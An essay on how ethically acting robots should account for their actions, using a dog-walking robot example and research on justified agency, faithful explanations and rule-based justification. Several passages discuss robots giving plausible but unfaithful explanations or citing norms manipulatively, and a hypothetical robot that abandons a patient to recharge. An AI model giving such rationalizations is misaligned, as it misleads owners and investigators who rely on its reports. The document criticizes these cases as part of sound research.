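# Machine explanation of actions: why robots that act ethically should be able to account for what they did

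## What it means for a machine to account for an action

A robot is walking a dog when it lets go of the leash to save a person in danger. It comes home later without the dog. The owner wants to know what happened and why.

The example comes from Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, a magazine article on machine ethics, a field in which engineers and philosophers try to build machines that weigh right and wrong when they act. Researchers in a neighbouring field, explainable AI, try to make computer systems' decisions understandable to people. Machine explanation of actions belongs to both fields. It concerns how a robot, or any machine that acts on its own, can answer when someone asks about something it did, and how anyone could tell whether the answer gives the real reasons. Most people would agree that the dog's owner should get some kind of answer, but what kind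 is less obvious.

### Report, explanation and justification

An account is whatever the machine gives, or its records provide, in reply. A report is a statement of what the machine did and what followed. The dog-walking robot might say, "I let go of the leash at the crossing, and the dog ran off towards the park." An explanation is a statement of what caused the action, including the machine's goals and its beliefs (the information it holds about the world). The robot might add, "I let go because I predicted that a van would hit the woman in front of me, and I could not reach her while holding the dog." A justification is a statement of the norms or values that made the action acceptable, such as "Keeping a person from serious injury matters more than keeping hold of a dog." A norm is a rule that members of a community follow and expect others to follow.

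The owner can accept part of the robot's account and reject the rest. She might believe what it says about the van but think it should have shouted a warning and kept the dog. Or she might agree that people come before dogs but doubt that there was a van.

Engineers have their own reason to distinguish a report from an explanation, since the two need different records. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) lists a machine's ability to report which actions it carried out separately from its ability to explain the decisions it made while planning them. A log of actions is enough for a report. To explain a decision, the machine has to store the alternatives it considered and its reasons for choosing one over the others, in a form it can search later. A robot that logged only its motor commands could give the time of the leash's release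 to a tenth of a second but could not explain the decision to release it.

Explanation and justification are harder to separate, because one sentence can serve as both, and people routinely mix them. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a pedestrian who says he took the long way round to avoid walking across a neighbour's lawn. His answer gives his reason for the detour and also shows why nobody should object to it. Langley wants machines to do the same, and uses "justified agency" to mean the ability to follow society's norms and explain one's activities in those terms.

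The sentence "I let go because my rules put people before pets" is a true explanation if such a rule figured in the choice, which an engineer could check by inspecting the robot. Whether it also justifies the action depends on whether the rule is a good one and whether it fitted the situation at the crossing, and inspecting the robot alone can't settle that.

### Cause, purpose and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, discuss social robots, which work among people who did not build them. They argue that people can ask such a robot three questions about something it did: what caused the action, what purpose it served, and which norms the system took into account.

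The cause matters because different events can look the same from outside. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops an object, either because it fumbles or because it mistakenly believes a user told it to. In the leash case, the gripper may have slipped, the robot may have misheard a shout in the street as an order to let go, or it may have released the dog in order to run. The dog is gone in every case, but the owner should respond differently to each, by getting the gripper repaired, complaining about the speech recognition, or thinking about the robot's priorities. Often the quickest way to tell the causes apart is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. For example, if the cause was a slipping gripper, the dog would be home had the gripper worked properly.

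Knowing the purpose of a robot's action helps people predict what it will do as well as understand what it did. An owner who learns that the robot let go in order to reach the woman can guess that it would let go again for a child in the road, but probably not for a dropped glove. Arnold and colleagues insist that a stated purpose has to match something in the machine's internal operation. People can often predict a machine quite well by reading purposes into it. Arnold and colleagues grant that good prediction may matter more than explanation for some joint tasks, but they don't want such prediction to be called explanation.

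On norms, they describe a robot with a low battery that stands still because a child is blocking its charging station. Someone who doesn't know about the child sees a robot that failed to recharge. Mentioning the child and the norm against hitting children changes what the action was. They also criticize a robot that says it is only trying to help when nothing in its design represents helping. They call such talk "crass and manipulative" because the norm the robot cites has no necessary connection with how it chooses.

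They also hold that citing a norm doesn't by itself justify an action. On their view, an explanation that refers to norms only describes why the action occurred and isn't meant to clear the robot of blame. This is stricter than Langley's usage, and the strictness seems right, because a robot may have followed a bad rule exactly.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

An account of the leash could be false and still satisfy the owner. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software, calls an explanation "plausible" to the extent that it convinces people and "faithful" to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. By the same definitions, a robot's account is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the action, and it can be plausible without being faithful.

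Suppose the robot's gripper overheated and opened by itself, a second before a woman stumbled nearby. If the robot later says that it let go of the leash to save her, its account is plausible, because the owner has no reason to doubt it. But the account is unfaithful, because her stumble did not cause the release. Now suppose instead that the robot's vision software mistook a cardboard figure outside a cinema for a person about to fall into the road, and the robot dropped the leash and ran to catch it. "I let go to save a person, who turned out to be cardboard" would strike most owners as a bad excuse, but it is faithful, and more useful than the first account to whoever has to repair the robot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly points out that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can get an answer wrong and still give a faithful explanation of how it got there.

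A machine's explanation can differ from its actual reasoning even when nobody intends to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text about it. Training makes the second component sound more like a person giving reasons, but doesn't tie those reasons to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all when the decision bears on whether a judge releases a prisoner and the judge takes the text for the model's real reasoning.

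Listening carefully doesn't help much in judging whether an explanation is faithful either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge this by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test explanations against the model's behaviour or its inner workings, and they have not agreed on how. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats checking faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation of a complicated model will be completely faithful, since any explanation short enough to use leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of case.

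### Three robots that researchers have called ethical

In practice, "a robot that acts ethically" has meant a machine that checks its options for harm, or against a short list of duties, before it acts.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wanted a robot that would stop someone from walking into a hole. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the robot's internal simulator, which predicts the consequences of each possible action for itself and others nearby. Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the rule for choosing an action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself; otherwise, it picks the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. In tests, another robot played the human and a patch of floor represented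 the hole. The robot stopped a single "human" from reaching the hole in every run. With two "humans" to save at once, it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The Science News Explores article wrongly says it "usually" saved neither. Winfield doesn't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. A later version, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), ran on Nao, a doll-sized humanoid robot.

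In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) of Tufts University describe a Nao robot they programmed to refuse orders. Before accepting an order, the robot should be able to establish that it knows how to do the action, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to obey because of the speaker's role, and would break no norm by doing it. In the demonstration, a person orders the robot to walk forward off the edge of a surface. Its sonar detects no support ahead, and it answers that it cannot, "as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot replies that it is unsafe. Then the person promises to catch it. The program allows exceptions to the safety rule, and the robot walks when ordered again. After a refusal, the dialogue software looks up the facts that blocked the action, and the robot gives them as its reasons. The researchers wrote part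 of this lookup by hand for these particular cases and say they want a more general method.

In *Robot Be Good* (2010), computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe how they programmed their Nao robot to remind patients to take medicine. The robot balances three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of going without it, and respecting the patient's right to refuse. A learning algorithm derived a general principle for balancing them from particular cases in which people had settled on the right decision. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A physician enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause and how soon, and the robot uses this to work out when to remind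 the patient again and when to e-mail the physician. The Andersons see it as an advantage that such a robot can refer to its principle when someone asks it to justify its behavior.

### Explicit rules and trained networks

All three robots choose their actions using explicit rules in their programs. The rules are written in logic or something close to it, and a person can read them. The Andersons' principle came from a learning algorithm, but this matters little because the learning ended before the robot went near a patient and produced a principle that anyone can put into a sentence. Researchers still build robots this way. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes robots that store their beliefs, goals and current plans as separate items. Such a robot tracks which actions normally follow one another. When its next step would surprise the person watching,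 as dropping a leash in the middle of a walk presumably would, it uses those items to explain the step.

Designers instead train a neural network by showing it many examples while a procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit. If such a network ran the dog-walking robot from end to end, it would turn camera images into movements, and no line in it would rank people above pets. The robot might well let go of the leash at the right moments, but it would have no stored reason that it could look up afterwards.

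An account would then have to come from somewhere else, typically a simpler model fitted to the network's behaviour afterwards. Arnold and colleagues think this is inadequate, and illustrate the problem with an old example from the philosophy of science. The sun's angle and the length of a flagpole's shadow are enough to calculate the flagpole's height, but the shadow doesn't cause that height. Similarly, a pattern that predicts when a network will drop the leash may not be what causes it to do so. Langley concludes that only insight into why a machine acted should count as an explanation, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

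*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers help an outsider predict what the models will do in related cases, though some of the explanations are badly misleading. Explicit rules don't guarantee a good explanation either. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked like any other claim. Winfield's robot followed a rule only a few lines long, but the rule alone doesn't explain why the robot let both of its charges reach the hole in 14 runs, when it had time to save one. Winfield's team found from the videos that the robot would start towards one, detect the other, turn, and lose the time it needed.

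The rules also depend on facts about the robot's surroundings. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and noted that the case studies for these systems either use very simple methods to turn sensor readings into facts or have the facts supplied. A robot on a real street would have to identify people and vans itself, most likely with a trained network. If asked why it let go of the leash, it could cite its rule exactly and still be unable to explain why it mistook a cardboard figure for a person.

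## The robot that let go of the leash: why an account is owed

A long Science News Explores article describes two ways of giving a robot ethics. Programmers can write rules for it, or it can work out its own rules from examples of people behaving well. The article then says that either kind of robot must be able to explain its actions, and illustrates this with four sentences about a dog-walking robot. The first three tell the story up to the robot's return without the dog. The fourth, in brackets, adds that the robot's ethics should also prompt it to look for the lost dog.

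For perhaps half a minute, saving the person mattered more than holding on to the dog. After that, nobody was in danger, the dog was loose near traffic, and the robot's original duty applied again. If the robot walks straight home, it has to account for both letting go of the dog and not looking for it. A good reason for letting go doesn't excuse the failure to look.

Langley gives a human version of the case, in which a man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on the sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on turns. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that reaching the hospital mattered more than traffic laws or politeness. His defence has the same structure as the robot's. His care on the turns resembles going back for the dog, since in both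 cases the emergency suspends only the norms that conflict with responding to it. One difference is that the dog's owner has lost her dog, while nobody in Langley's story seems to lose anything.

Langley wants machines that can defend their actions as the driver does, and he builds this ability from two others. A system has "explainable agency" if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and "normative agency" if it follows its society's norms as far as possible. He proposes that any system with both will also have justified agency, without any further mechanism. He treats this as a hypothesis that could fail, for instance if norms turn out to work differently from ordinary goals. To test it, he suggests building the two abilities separately, merging them and checking whether the result can give acceptable justifications. The leash case would be a fair test, because the simplest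 justifications in his scheme treat norms as hard constraints, and the robot would have to explain why one norm gave way to another.

Science News Explores doesn't argue for its claim that robots "must" be able to account for their actions, presumably because it seems obvious. There are at least five arguments for it, and they support rather different requirements, some of which a video file would meet.

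### Getting the dog back

The owner most urgently needs to know where the robot let go, when, which way the dog ran and whether it was hurt. If the robot had a phone connection, it should have called her from the crossing.

Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, discuss a grimmer case known as the Molly problem. An empty self-driving vehicle hits a young girl crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. In a public survey about what should happen next, respondents expected the vehicle to be aware of the collision, stop, warn other road users and alert the emergency services. Most also wanted it to store data for reconstructing the accident, such as the time and place, whether and when it recognised the girl as human, and whether it tried to avoid her. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software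 that can't recall such things, 12% did not and 15% were unsure.

A survey of what people expect doesn't prove that anyone owes it to them, but the practical reason behind the answers is hard to dispute. An injured child needs an ambulance and a lost dog needs someone searching the right streets, no matter who was at fault or why the robot let go. The same would be true if the robot had dropped the leash through clumsiness, so this argument supports only a duty to report.

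### One dropped leash, several causes

The owner also needs to know whether she lost her dog because the gripper slipped, because the robot let go to make a rescue, or for some other reason. For example, the company that rents out the robots might have secretly programmed them to let go whenever a dog pulled hard enough to strain the arm. From across the road, that would look like a gripper fault.

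Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) have this sort of case in mind when they cite the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. They say the scandal showed that even experts can find a complex system's behaviour very hard to understand. They think explainability is crucial wherever someone has to tell intentional misconduct from a malfunction.

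A list of movements won't be enough for that. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) gives the example of his daughter hitting her brother. "I raised my right arm and moved it forward at high velocity" correctly describes how she did it, but her father wants to know why, such as that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal. Likewise, the dog's owner needs to know what led to the command to open the gripper: what the vision software detected, what path it predicted for the van, and which options the planning software compared.

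A log can record all of that, and there is some reason to prefer it to the robot's own explanation. Salvini and colleagues advise investigators not to accept a robot's spoken explanation at face value, because it is composed after the event and may misrepresent how the robot made its decision. They also worry that judges who know little about AI will believe whatever a robot says. They point out that in aviation, investigators explain a crash by using the black box's data together with all the other evidence. So, on the second argument, we need a record that includes the robot's internal states and somebody competent to read it.

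### Breaking a norm

Dog walkers are supposed to keep hold of the dog, and people expect someone who breaks a norm like that to say why. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle connect this expectation to the fact that human obligations often conflict. People have to keep some and drop others, and they later give their reasons for the choice to avoid or reduce blame. Robots that live among people will face the same conflicts, so Scheutz and Malle conclude that these robots must understand how people might blame them and be able to respond with justifications that people find acceptable.

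Scheutz and Malle give the example of a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible and get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but the connection is down and it can't reach the supervisor, so it will break a rule whatever it does. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving this conflict with a principle associated with Kant, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Because the robot can't get permission, it drops the duty to do so, records its reasoning and later uses the record to justify itself to the supervisor.

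The dog-walking robot can't use this way out. It was able to hold the leash and it was able to reach the woman, and it only lacked the ability to do both at once. Neither duty was impossible taken alone, so the robot has to say which mattered more and why. (The shopping robot in the next case computes answers of this kind from formal rules.)

Scheutz and Malle have taken some first steps towards a robot that could account for its actions. Their software has a list of forbidden actions. When a plan includes one of them, the software searches for a permitted alternative. If it finds none, it consults a separate moral reasoner, if the robot has one, about whether to make an exception. The action stays on the list even if an exception is made. The software also stores where it looked for alternatives and proposed exceptions. If a robot built this way let go of the leash, doing so would remain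 forbidden, and the record would show one exception and the alternatives that had failed.

Couldn't the owner just watch a video of the rescue? The video would show that letting go was a good thing to do, but it wouldn't show that the robot did it for a good reason. Robbins imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced. It might happen to be the best move available, but nobody should take that player's advice on the next one. Similarly, a robot might drop the leash because the dog was slowing it down, hurry on, and knock the woman clear of the van by accident. The video would look splendid. A justification is only worth having here if it gives the reason the robot acted on, and for that the owner depends on the robot's own decision process. (Whether hearing the reason makes people blame a robot less is a separate question, which experimenters have studied.)

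### Robots that refuse orders

The robot departed from the task its owner gave it, although it didn't disobey anyone outright, since nobody had ordered it to let the woman get hurt. Recent work on robots that refuse orders is therefore relevant. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that it is meaningless to give machines the ability to refuse unless they can also give considered reasons for refusing. They begin with two answers that could well be true but are useless to the person asking. A household robot, asked why it never brought the beer, replies that it decided to do something else. A driverless car, asked by its horrified passenger why it ran a stop sign, answers that driving is optimized for efficiency.

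Slavkovik and colleagues give another example that resembles the leash case. A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest, and the second patient's own robot is too far away to help. The nurse robot goes to the second patient. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule a robot that refuses an order because the order endangers the user or is illegal or unethical, provided the user accepts liability for what follows. They wouldn't allow it when the refusal protects somebody else from serious harm, so the thirsty patient can't insist on the water. By the same reasoning, the dog's owner couldn't have insisted that the robot keep hold of the leash, even if she had been standing next to it.

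They ask a robot that tries a task and fails only for a trace of what it attempted and observed, but a justification has to show why the robot made its decision and why another decision would not have been possible. The dog-walking robot would have to show that it couldn't have reached the woman with the dog in tow, and that a shout wouldn't have been enough. This seems a lot to demand of a choice made in a second or so. A robot with an internal simulator like Winfield's could at least list the alternatives it had simulated and the outcome it predicted for each.

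The comparison with refusals is imperfect because a refusal comes before the action. The thirsty patient who is refused can argue, call a nurse or wait, but the dog's owner learns of the robot's decision too late to object, so the explanation is her only check on it. She also never chose to accept liability, and presumably it stays with whoever had it before the walk. Slavkovik and colleagues present all this in a position paper and leave building such a robot to future work.

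### Moor's criterion and the "ethical zombie"

The philosopher James Moor classified machines by their relation to ethics. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) describes three levels. An implicit agent can't tell good behaviour from bad, but its makers built it to behave well. An explicit agent applies ethical rules. A full agent has desires, intentions and free will, as people do. Dennis and Fisher report that, in Moor's classification, explicit agents should be able to justify their choices. If the dog-walking robot is an explicit agent, it should be able to justify letting go of the leash.

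This is a weak argument on the owner's behalf because it is only about what to call the robot. The rental company could escape the requirement by describing its robot as an implicit agent, and her dog would still be lost. Dennis and Fisher have a better reason of their own. They say people put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why. In that comparison, the demand for an explanation comes from the importance of the value at stake, which doesn't depend on how the machine works inside.

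Winfield's robot raises an objection to the criterion. He used to think that an ethical robot was impossible because it would need a human-like ability to reason. He now thinks a robot can follow ethical rules without thinking about them. He calls such a robot an "ethical zombie", since its program compels it to do the right thing and it has no awareness that a choice exists. A zombie might rescue the woman every time and be unable to explain its action afterwards. The objection is that a robot that behaves well shouldn't also have to explain itself.

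One reply is that telling the owner is part of behaving well. A human dog walker who saved a stranger's life, then came home and didn't mention the dog, would have done something wrong. If a robot doesn't explain its actions, its builders may also be able to do so. Winfield's team explained their own robot's failures by watching the videos, and an owner could get a good account of a zombie's actions in the same way. Winfield didn't offer the zombie as an argument against explanation, and he is among the researchers who have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots.

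Scheutz told Science News Explores that a robot should recognize that it has a choice, consider the consequences of each option and be able to explain its reasoning once it has chosen. In his example, a person who doesn't know that stew is still cooking tells a robot to clean the stove. If the robot silently declined, it would seem broken, and the person might well repeat the order. If it mentions the stew, the person can move the pot. This is a good argument for speaking while someone can still act on what the robot says. It supports a shouted warning or a call to the owner at the crossing, but it is a weaker argument for an explanation once the robot is home.

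### Trust and the next walk

Even if the owner finds her dog, she still has to decide whether the robot may take it out again, and one good outcome is weak evidence that it should.

Baum and colleagues think good behaviour alone can't settle such questions when a machine acts on incomplete information. They imagine a hospital robot serving three patients in separate rooms, who can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot doesn't learn how urgent a call is, because patients would be tempted to exaggerate. It has to rely on probabilities, so it will sometimes make a choice that turns out to be wrong, however good its principles are. Someone who sees only the wrong choice can't tell whether the robot took a sensible risk or followed a bad rule.

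Baum and colleagues also describe a robot in a room with a patient who needs resuscitating. If it helps, it won't have enough power left to get back to its charging station, and other patients will probably need resuscitating later. A robot that simply maximizes expected benefit may leave without helping and go to recharge. They expect that nobody who saw this would trust the robot, and they want explicit moral principles to rule out this behavior.

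They propose that the robot decide by weighing arguments. It lists the situations it might be in and applies each relevant principle to each situation. The resulting arguments are stronger when the situation is more likely or the principle is more important. The robot stores these arguments, so its explanation comes directly from the decision process, and a person can work through them and reach the same result independently.

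Suppose the robot multiplies probability by importance, and counts protecting a person as 100 times as important as holding the leash. It gives a probability of 1 to the claim that it ought to hold the leash, other things being equal, so that reason has a strength of 1. If it puts the chance that the van will hit the woman at 1 in 20, the reason for letting go has a strength of 5, and it lets go. It would also let go at 1 in 50, where the strength is 2, but not at 1 in 200, where it is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but if the dog's owner saw the real ones, she would learn how small a risk makes the robot let go, which a film of the rescue could not show her. If it lets go at 1 in 50, her dog may often be loose in the street because of dangers that would not have led to any harm. She might reasonably ask for a different weighting, or for a robot that shouts a warning before it lets go.

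Baum and colleagues work with a toy example and leave open how to turn the stored arguments into explanations people can follow. They also admit that if an opaque network made the decision, arguments reconstructed afterwards might be rationalizations rather than the true reasons for it.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea think people can trust a moral agent whose reasons they can't see if its designers give it a moral framework and let it learn the rest from data. Testers can then compare its choices with what the framework recommends. They don't consider good behaviour in training sufficient, since an agent that has memorized its examples may fail in new situations. The leash robot might therefore go through a thousand staged crossings before it handles a real dog, and if it did well, it would be reasonable to send it out. But the owner is asking about the crossing where it lost her dog, and she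 can't tell from a good average whether that was one of the failures.

She may also want to dispute the decision. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning. A good counter-argument, he says, has to start from what led to the decision. He acknowledges, however, that engineers can diagnose some faults from outputs alone, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. And even when they know why a network went wrong, they often can't do much beyond retraining it.

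### Should the owner be talking to the robot at all?

Robbins holds that only human beings can be morally accountable, so they should control decisions that can do harm. On this view, the robot owes the owner nothing, and the company that sent it out with her dog should answer for its coming back alone.

This seems right about responsibility, and most of the five arguments still hold. "The robot decided" isn't an acceptable answer from a company, and the company can't give a better one unless the robot kept some record of how it decided. Robbins himself says that the point of an explanation is to let a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a machine's decision. He therefore thinks it should go to the person using the machine, who isn't always the person affected. For example, a doctor can evaluate a heat map of a brain scan, but most patients can't. The dog's owner is both the user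 and the person affected. She couldn't have overruled the robot in the second it had to decide, so she can only control whether it goes out again and with what instructions.

The objection is also a reason to be wary of letting a robot speak for its makers. Salvini and colleagues ask whether a robot's account would be neutral, and repeat another writer's suggestion that car makers might set drowsiness alarms to go off at the first sign of a tired driver, to limit their liability. They also note that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to interpret a machine's data, which is awkward if the manufacturer is a party to the lawsuit. A robot that let go of the leash because its gripper was cheap could say "I put people first" and make the failure sound like a moral decision. The owner therefore needs access to the robot's recorded data as well as its explanation.

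### Robbins's catch

Robbins has a more radical objection to asking machines for explanations. He thinks that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision. His daughter owes one when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks the same is true of machines. Nobody is harmed if a program can't explain a move in the board game Go. Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest should be judged by its accuracy, which he gives as 93%, compared with 73% for human operators.

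Robbins argues that we shouldn't use machine learning for any decision that does need an explanation. Suppose a trained network rejects a loan application and outputs reasons for the rejection. Someone has to check that those reasons are acceptable, and can only do so by already knowing which considerations ought to count. But a person who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and wouldn't need the network.

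Dropping the leash clearly requires an explanation, because the owner lost her dog. So on his view, explicit rules should govern the choice between the dog and the woman. Such a rule is easy to write, since "people before dogs" is enough. Detecting the woman is harder. Everyone agrees that a person in danger is an acceptable consideration, but nobody can write down what a person in danger looks like to a camera. The catch works only if whoever can name the right considerations can also program a machine to detect them. This may be true of a loan applicant's debts and savings, which arrive as numbers, but it isn't true at a street crossing, where a robot without a trained network would probably not notice the woman.

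Buijsman argues that such opaque networks may contribute to a decision as long as somebody can explain it without relying on them. He describes a hospital system that suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of determining whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors then explain their diagnosis by the test results. At an insurance company, software pays out the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to an employee, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

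There is no time to involve an employee at the crossing, but the robot could use part of the idea. If its network raised an alarm, the robot could measure the van's speed and distance with a range sensor and apply a written rule to the measurements. It could then justify treating the van as dangerous without appealing to the network. It would still rely on the network to identify the thing in the van's path as a person and not a cardboard figure. Keeping the image would let somebody check that identification afterwards, but it wouldn't show why the network had made any mistake.

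### Which arguments need the robot's own reasons

People searching for the dog need only a report, and a log of the robot's position with some video would supply most of it. Finding out why the robot dropped the leash takes a fuller record and someone competent to interpret it. Neither task requires the robot to be able to justify what it did.

The arguments from broken norms and from trust do need the robot's own justification, as does Moor's criterion, though that criterion gives the owner little by itself. A justification is the robot's own if its reasons come from the robot's decision, so an engineer could read it out to the owner just as well as the robot could. But the engineer couldn't work out those reasons from the footage, which would look the same whether the robot put the woman first or treated the dog as a nuisance. Before the first walk, someone has to make sure the robot will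 store the norms it applied, the weight it gave them and the alternatives it rejected, or at least enough of its inputs for engineers to run the decision again.

A robot controlled entirely by a trained network would have no such reasons to store. The company could show the owner what the robot saw and did, and could give its own reasons for trusting the network with her dog, but it would have no justification from the robot to pass on.

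## The shopping robot: justifications computed from rules

A robot goes shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for either but not for both. It could take both without being stopped, but it has a rule against stealing. So it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. When it comes home, the user asks why it didn't bring both.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, use this errand to show how a robot can justify its actions with the same rules it used to choose them. They wanted to turn Langley's idea of justified agency into working software. Their robot keeps its norms, their order of importance, and a way to reconstruct the alternatives it didn't choose, which is most of what the dog's owner would want a robot to keep. The shop and the robot are simulated.

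### Two rules in temporal logic

The program describes the shop with statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is holding the watch", "the robot has bought the watch" and "the robot has left the store". At each step the robot picks up an item, puts one down, buys one or leaves. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through or could have gone through. Picking up the glasses, buying them and leaving is one trajectory, and pocketing both the glasses and the watch is another.

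A rule against stealing has to apply to whole trajectories, because there is nothing wrong with holding an unpaid watch until you walk out with it. Logicians write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "now and at every later step", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". Kasenberg and colleagues add a way of counting how many times a trajectory breaks a rule, and call the result violation enumeration language. Their robot has two rules:

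⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and o stands for any item in the shop. The first rule forbids the robot from ever leaving the store while holding an item it hasn't bought. The second requires it to leave at some point while holding the item. The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable, which means the robot receives a penalty for each item for which the formula fails. If the first rule simply began "for every item", a robot that had stolen one watch would receive no further penalty for stealing everything else in the shop.

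### Cost, weight and priority

The violation cost of a trajectory under a rule is the number of items for which the rule fails. Here are the costs for five ways of leaving the shop:

| How the robot leaves | Cost under the rule against stealing | Cost under the rule to bring everything |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses, leaves the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch, leaves the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch, steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
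| Steals both | 2 | 0 |
| Takes nothing | 0 | 2 |

The designers give every rule a weight and a priority so that the robot can compare the rows. Among rules of the same priority, the robot multiplies each cost by the rule's weight, adds up the results and prefers the smallest total. It never trades off rules of different priority. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a party guest who would rather not forget people's names but would never kill someone to avoid forgetting them, however many names there were.

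In the shop, the rule against stealing has priority 1 and the rule to bring everything has priority 0, so their weights don't matter. The weights would matter if both rules had the same priority. If the weights were also equal, stealing the watch and leaving it behind would each carry a penalty of 1, and the robot would be indifferent between them.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a more recent program that schedules nurses' shifts and can explain the schedule. It uses only weights. Ignoring a nurse's preference incurs 3 penalty points. Understaffing a shift incurs 5, plus 1 for each missing nurse. If the points simply add up, the software would leave a shift one nurse short (6 points) to avoid ignoring three nurses' preferences (9 points). A hospital might not want that, and a strict priority for staffing would prevent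 it.

The shopping robot chooses its actions using value iteration, a standard procedure that calculates how well the robot can still do from each state it might reach. The first two rows of the table tie for best, so the robot picks one arbitrarily, in this example the glasses.

### Answering "why"

The user asks a contrastive question, about why the robot did one thing rather than another. The program represents the question as "why φ?", where φ is a formula about what the robot did, and assumes that another program has already translated it from English. It then checks whether φ is true. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the premise is false, and the robot replies, "I bought the glasses."

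If the premise is true, the program checks whether φ could have been false. As Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) explain in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, the planner sets aside the robot's usual rules and looks for a trajectory that makes φ false. If it finds none, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible, as it does when the user asks why it didn't buy everything. It doesn't mention that it had too little money, because the program doesn't try to find out what made the alternative impossible. A user who had given the robot too little cash might reasonably want to be told.

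When an alternative exists, the program builds a counterfactual trajectory to compare with the real one. It restores the robot's rules, adds "make φ false" as a new rule that outranks them all, and runs the planner again. The result is the best the robot could have done by its own standards if it had been forced to make φ false. If the user asks, "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?", the new rule forces the robot to leave with both items, so only the third and fourth rows of the table remain. The planner chooses the third, in which the robot buys the watch and steals the glasses. This seems fair, because comparing the robot's conduct with stealing both items would make it look better than it should.

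The last step is to compare the violations. The real trajectory has a violation score of 0 for stealing and 1 for leaving an item behind, and the counterfactual has the reverse. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so the counterfactual is worse. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules." If the user asks how it would have done that, it lists the actions: pick up both items, buy the watch, leave. If she asks which rules it would have broken, it names the unpaid glasses. If she asks how that would have been worse, it answers that leaving with the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

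Sometimes the two trajectories are equally good. If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, for example, the program finds that buying the watch would have been just as good. The robot then says that it could have avoided buying the glasses and that this "would not have broken more important rules," whereas a person might well make up a reason.

Comparing an action with one alternative also keeps the answer short. Winikoff (2026) measures this in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* for software that stores its beliefs, goals and plans separately. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer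 has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers using it. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) likewise shortens robots' spoken comparisons of two plans by having them narrate only the differences.

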